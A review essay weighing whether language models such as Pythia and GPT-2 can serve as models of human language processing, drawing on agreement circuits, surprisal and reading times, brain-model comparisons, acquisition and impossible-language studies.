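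A bigger problem is that agreement is only a small part of predicting text, and may be an easy part. A few dozen neurons handle most of it in Pythia-1b. Two systems could therefore be similar overall and still handle agreement differently. For example, the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied marks singular subjects, but Pythia-1b apparently doesn't. A linguist who wants to know whether speakers mark them would get a different hypothesis from each network.

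Networks may converge on the same algorithm more often than on the same circuit. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across training runs, even as their weights became more different. Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) traced four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, they found that the algorithm stayed the same while the components carrying it out changed. These results are encouraging for comparing models with people at the level of algorithms, though they all come from artificial networks.

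### Resnik's aliens

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, argues that language models are useful tools for studying people but poor models of them. Resnik takes a model to have parts and relations that correspond to those of the thing it models, and finds no good case for such correspondences at any of Marr's levels.

Resnik thinks the physical comparison between language models and brains needs little discussion, because the researchers behind today's models gave up biological realism to get better results. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the differences are large and that researchers must work out how to abstract from them. But they reply that artificial networks have still been informative about vision, and that some details of Transformers resemble theories of human working memory more than one might have expected.

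The main disagreement concerns algorithms. Resnik gives examples of similar problems with different solutions. Sharks and dolphins both hunt prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Two programs can calculate the tenth number, 55, in different ways. One keeps the last two numbers and adds them, which takes 8 additions. The other works out each number by calculating both of its predecessors from scratch, which takes 54.

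Neither example refutes the contravariance principle. The principle concerns hard tasks, and computing Fibonacci numbers is easy. Sharks and dolphins start from different sensory information, but language models and people also start from different information, since most models learn from text alone.

Resnik therefore asks us to imagine two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who come to Earth after billions of years of separate evolution. Within a year they have read nearly everything ever written and talk brilliantly. They let scientists probe their brains freely. Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find the same mechanisms in their brains as in ours. In medicine, researchers choose an animal because they already know that it shares the relevant mechanism with people. They study influenza in ferrets because ferret lungs resemble human lungs, and tumours in mice because mice and people share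 cancer-related genetic pathways.

Futrell and Mahowald don't share the intuition about the aliens, and would welcome "cognitive xenobiology". They say that dolphin scientists would learn a lot if they were given sharks with easily probed brains. The scientists would have to ask what catching prey really requires, and whether some abstract description fits both animals. This is a good reason to study the sharks, but it is a weaker claim than convergence. The scientists would be learning from a contrast between the animals, and the sharks' electric sensing would be a bad hypothesis about how dolphins hunt.

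Resnik also argues that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very distinct subproblems. This matters because independent subproblems multiply the number of good solutions. Five subproblems with three good solutions each would give 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 good solutions overall. If a solution to one subproblem ruled out most solutions to the others, there might be only a few. Futrell and Mahowald think that psycholinguists have overemphasised the division into sounds, syntax, meaning and use, and they cite experiments from the 1990s that point to much more unified processing. That evidence about how people combine these kinds of information helps their case, but it doesn't settle how many other ways of combining them would work.

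Resnik doubts that one elegant theory will cover everything at the computational level, since evolution adapts old parts rather than redesigning from scratch. Even a successful theory of what people compute would have to connect with a biologically plausible account of processes in many specialised parts of the brain. Futrell and Mahowald think this worry is really about algorithms, and they agree that researchers should be explicit about the level they mean to explain. They read the past few years of research more optimistically than Resnik does.

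### What probabilities leave out

*Across the levels of analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026), another of the commentaries, makes a related point about reading. People slow down at unexpected words. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal are harder to process. Language models supply the probabilities used to calculate surprisal.

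Nair and Phillips compare this to the derivational theory of complexity, which linked the difficulty of a sentence to its number of transformations. Researchers now have far better measurements, but they are again relating one overall measure of complexity to one overall measure of difficulty, without the mental steps in between. For instance, one reader might predict the next word and save time when the prediction is right. Another might predict nothing, but find it easier to fit in words that suit the context. Both would slow down at improbable words, so we can't tell from a good correlation between surprisal and reading time which kind of reader people are.

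The correlation also fails for some sentence structures. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues (2024) found that surprisal underpredicts how much people slow down in garden-path sentences. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a set of reading times that isolates the effect of sentence structure, shows that models of different designs and sizes also tend to underestimate the extra effort people need to connect related words that are far apart. The models seem to capture the predictive part of reading but not the part that depends on memory.

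Futrell and Mahowald have suggested giving the models' predictions realistic limits on resources such as memory. This is sensible because a Transformer's access to earlier words in its input does not fade. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* describes a test of Transformers whose memory for earlier words did fade. They learned language, including syntax, better from about as many words as a child encounters, but their surprisal predicted human reading times worse. The study could not explain the worse predictions with existing accounts of why better language models sometimes fit reading times less well.

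Nair and Phillips want researchers to build models of the process itself, with word probabilities as one ingredient. Resnik and colleagues (2026) have built such a model. Each level of its network predicts the activity of the level below and passes on its errors, as some neuroscientists think the brain does. The model predicts reading times about as well as language models of similar size, and its parts have a clear interpretation.

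This criticism applies less to causal studies of networks than to surprisal, because causal studies describe the steps a network takes. But a Transformer takes the same number of steps for every word, so a researcher who wants to predict reading times from a circuit needs a further hypothesis about which of the circuit's properties should slow a human reader.

### Units that do not match

Such hypotheses are hard to find even without networks. In 2005 David Poeppel and David Embick pointed out that linguistics and neuroscience lack matching units. Linguists work with features, morphemes and noun phrases, and with operations such as combining two phrases. Neuroscientists work with neurons, groups of cells and cortical columns, and with events such as synchronised firing. Linguists also draw much finer distinctions than researchers who use brain scans to find where "syntax" happens. Even if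 both fields worked at the same level of detail, nobody would know which linguistic units and operations corresponded to which neural ones. Poeppel and Embick proposed describing language in terms of simple, general computations that groups of neurons could plausibly perform.

Part of this problem is easier to solve in language models. Researchers can identify a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to "plural" and an attention head that carries this information to the verb, and they can test both claims by intervening. So a linguistic unit can have a definite counterpart in a network even when no single neuron represents it. Poeppel and Embick were asking for this kind of link.

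The problem arises again between the network and the brain, because nobody knows what in a brain corresponds to an attention head. Cao and Yamins propose that researchers may map a model onto a brain only with the kinds of transformation needed to map one individual's brain onto another's. This standard would be a principled answer to the earlier worry that a flexible enough map can make anything fit, but Suzuki and Sugawara argue that it is hard to apply to language. In vision, the order of the brain's stages was fairly clear before anyone compared them with a network. Language has no such reference, and a 2016 survey found that specialists didn't even agree on the boundaries of Broca's area, the most famous language region.

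Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that Transformers predicted a substantial share of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. Transformers that had not been trained on any text also had some success. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same brain scans and concluded that simple variables such as sentence length and word position accounted for much of the fit. A model can therefore predict activity in language areas quite well without sharing any grammatical mechanism with the brain.

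### Comparing mechanisms with human data

Some researchers have gone beyond probabilities and compared attention with human memory. Many psycholinguists think that a reader who reaches a verb retrieves its subject from memory using cues such as "noun" and "singular", and that other nouns matching the cues interfere. Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, proposed that attention works in a similar way. They measured how widely a model spreads its attention at each word, using entropy:

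*H* = −Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub> log₂ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of attention that goes to word *i*. If all the attention goes to "key", the entropy is 0. If half goes to "key" and half to "cabinets", the entropy is 1 bit, which suggests competition between the two nouns. Entropy predicted reading times even after Ryu and Lewis took surprisal into account.

*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) used this idea to study what people retrieve. It compared an ordinary Transformer, which attends to words, with a Transformer Grammar, which builds phrases as it processes text and attends to those. Adding the ordinary model's entropy to a statistical model of reading times raised its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 35.2, while adding the Transformer Grammar's entropy raised it by 96.3. Each also explained something about reading times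 that the other didn't. The paper concludes that people keep two kinds of memory, one of syntactic structure and one of the sequence of words.

This is good evidence that phrases matter in human reading. It is weaker evidence that people share a mechanism with either model, because nobody intervened on the attention patterns to see whether the models depended on them. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* gives a reason to check. It examines four verb-to-subject heads in GPT-2 that Ryu and Lewis had identified earlier. In "The flower by the bed is", the researchers forced all four heads to attend only to "bed", then measured whether the model still preferred continuations that suit a flower. On a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. By this measure, redirecting the four heads did not have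 a reliably larger effect than redirecting four random heads, though a measure based on all possible next words did show a reliable difference.

A better way to compare networks with people is to take a mechanism that interventions have confirmed, work out where it should fail, and test people on those cases. Lakretz and colleagues did this in 2021 with the number units of an LSTM. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the units that store number over long distances are still storing the number of "keys" when "man" arrives. The network should therefore have trouble with "holds", and it did worse than chance on such inner verbs. People asked to spot agreement errors showed a very similar pattern overall, but they stayed above chance on these verbs. So people have something that the LSTM lacks, and the researchers knew to look for it in these verbs only because they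 knew how the network worked.

Existing human data can also help us choose between mechanisms. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggested that some Transformers mark plurals and leave singulars unmarked. If people do the same, the mark on a plural noun near the verb can wrongly make the verb plural, but a singular noun has no mark to cause the opposite error. This would explain why Bock and Miller's students made most of their errors after openings like "The key to the cabinets". Kathleen Eberhard proposed much the same explanation for speakers in 1997, so the idea didn't come from the networks. Still, the human errors fit this mechanism better than one with separate and equal units for singular and plural.

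### Why speakers acquire this grammar

Even a complete account of the adult mechanism would not explain how children acquire a grammar, which many linguists consider the main question. Chomsky called a grammar descriptively adequate if it correctly describes what speakers know, and a theory of language explanatorily adequate if it also accounts for how learners arrive at that grammar from the speech they hear. Children hear a limited sample that fits many grammars, yet they end up with much the same one.

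One topic of a 2025 debate in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* was whether language models can help explain linguistic competence. In the closing paper, *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, Chesi (2025) reports that nearly everyone who replied agreed that simulating language is not the same as explaining it. A model can produce perfect English without helping us understand why English is the way it is. Chesi accepts the distinction but complains that linguists often invoke "genuine explanation" without measurable criteria, and suggests two. A theory is descriptively better if it is smaller, and explanatorily better if a learner that embodies it acquires the language more efficiently from the kind of input children get.

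Chesi illustrates size with two toy grammars that Chomsky had discussed:

- Grammar 1: X → Y W B and X → Y W
- Grammar 2: X → B W Y and X → Y W

Let Y be "read", W "the book" and B "in the library". Both grammars have two rules and the same number of symbols, but Chomsky held that only Grammar 1 genuinely explains why "in the library" is optional. Chesi replies that we can measure the difference, because Grammar 1 can be shortened to X → Y W (B), where the brackets mark an optional part, and Grammar 2 can't be shortened.

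Chesi also objects to a common confusion between two things linguists distinguish, an adult's grammar and the capacity that let the child acquire it. A trained model resembles the adult's grammar, while the untrained network, including its architecture and its way of learning, corresponds to the child's capacity. A circuit for agreement belongs to the trained model. Changing a hidden state shows what makes the model choose "are", but to find out what made it acquire the circuit, a researcher has to change the architecture or the training and see whether a different circuit develops.

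Training records offer a starting point for comparing networks with human speakers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* followed Pythia-1b and ten copies of a smaller model that started from different random weights. At step 512, all of them still preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the ten copies' median accuracy on the sentence pairs was 96.9%. The paper calls this early because it is less than 2% of the way through training. But Pythia models process about two million word pieces at each step, so the copies had already processed about four billion. Suzuki and Sugawara estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about age 13.

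Networks may not need so much text, however. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, and some of these models have scored close to much larger ones on tests of grammar. But many of the best went through the same text hundreds of times or more, which no child does. Researchers could look for agreement circuits in such models, then remove particular kinds of sentence from the training text and see which circuits still form.

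Studies of "impossible languages", which no human community could have, change the language instead. Some linguists, including Chomsky, have argued that language models can't be informative about people because they learn such languages as easily as real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English and on altered versions of it, such as ones with scrambled word order. Futrell and Mahowald, two of its authors, report that every impossible version was harder to learn than English. They attribute this to general biases that happen to suit language, such as a preference for relations between nearby words.

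Critics have questioned both the comparison and the result. Tim Hunter (2024) objected that the study never compared rules that count words with rules that refer to phrases, the contrast linguists care about most. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 12 languages and found that a small GPT-2 mostly learned real languages more easily than their impossible counterparts, but some impossible languages were easier than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) reported that models often learn patterns found in no known language more easily than natural ones. The models seem to have biases toward natural languages, but these are weaker than those linguists attribute to children.

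Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model doesn't have to fail on every impossible language to be informative. They point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. They think the useful question is which biases explain the pattern of successes and failures. This seems right, although adults who learn a few artificial rules in a laboratory may not learn them the way children learn a first language.

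Kallini and colleagues' interventions show why we can't answer that question from a circuit alone. The models that had to place a number marker several words after the verb learned more slowly than the one that placed it right after the verb, but all of them developed the same solution. Someone who examined only the finished mechanisms would have little idea that one language had been easier to learn than the others, let alone why.

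Suzuki and Sugawara value such experiments mainly as tests of claims about what learning requires. They compare the experiments to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which agents separate into groups even though each stays put as long as about a third of its neighbours are of its own type. The model undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it didn't show why any real city is segregated. Similarly, a network that learned a grammatical rule from about as much input as a child gets, without any built-in grammar, would undermine the claim that nobody could learn the rule without one. Interventions are essential here because the network is a counterexample only if it has learned that rule and not a cruder one that gives the same answers on the test sentences.
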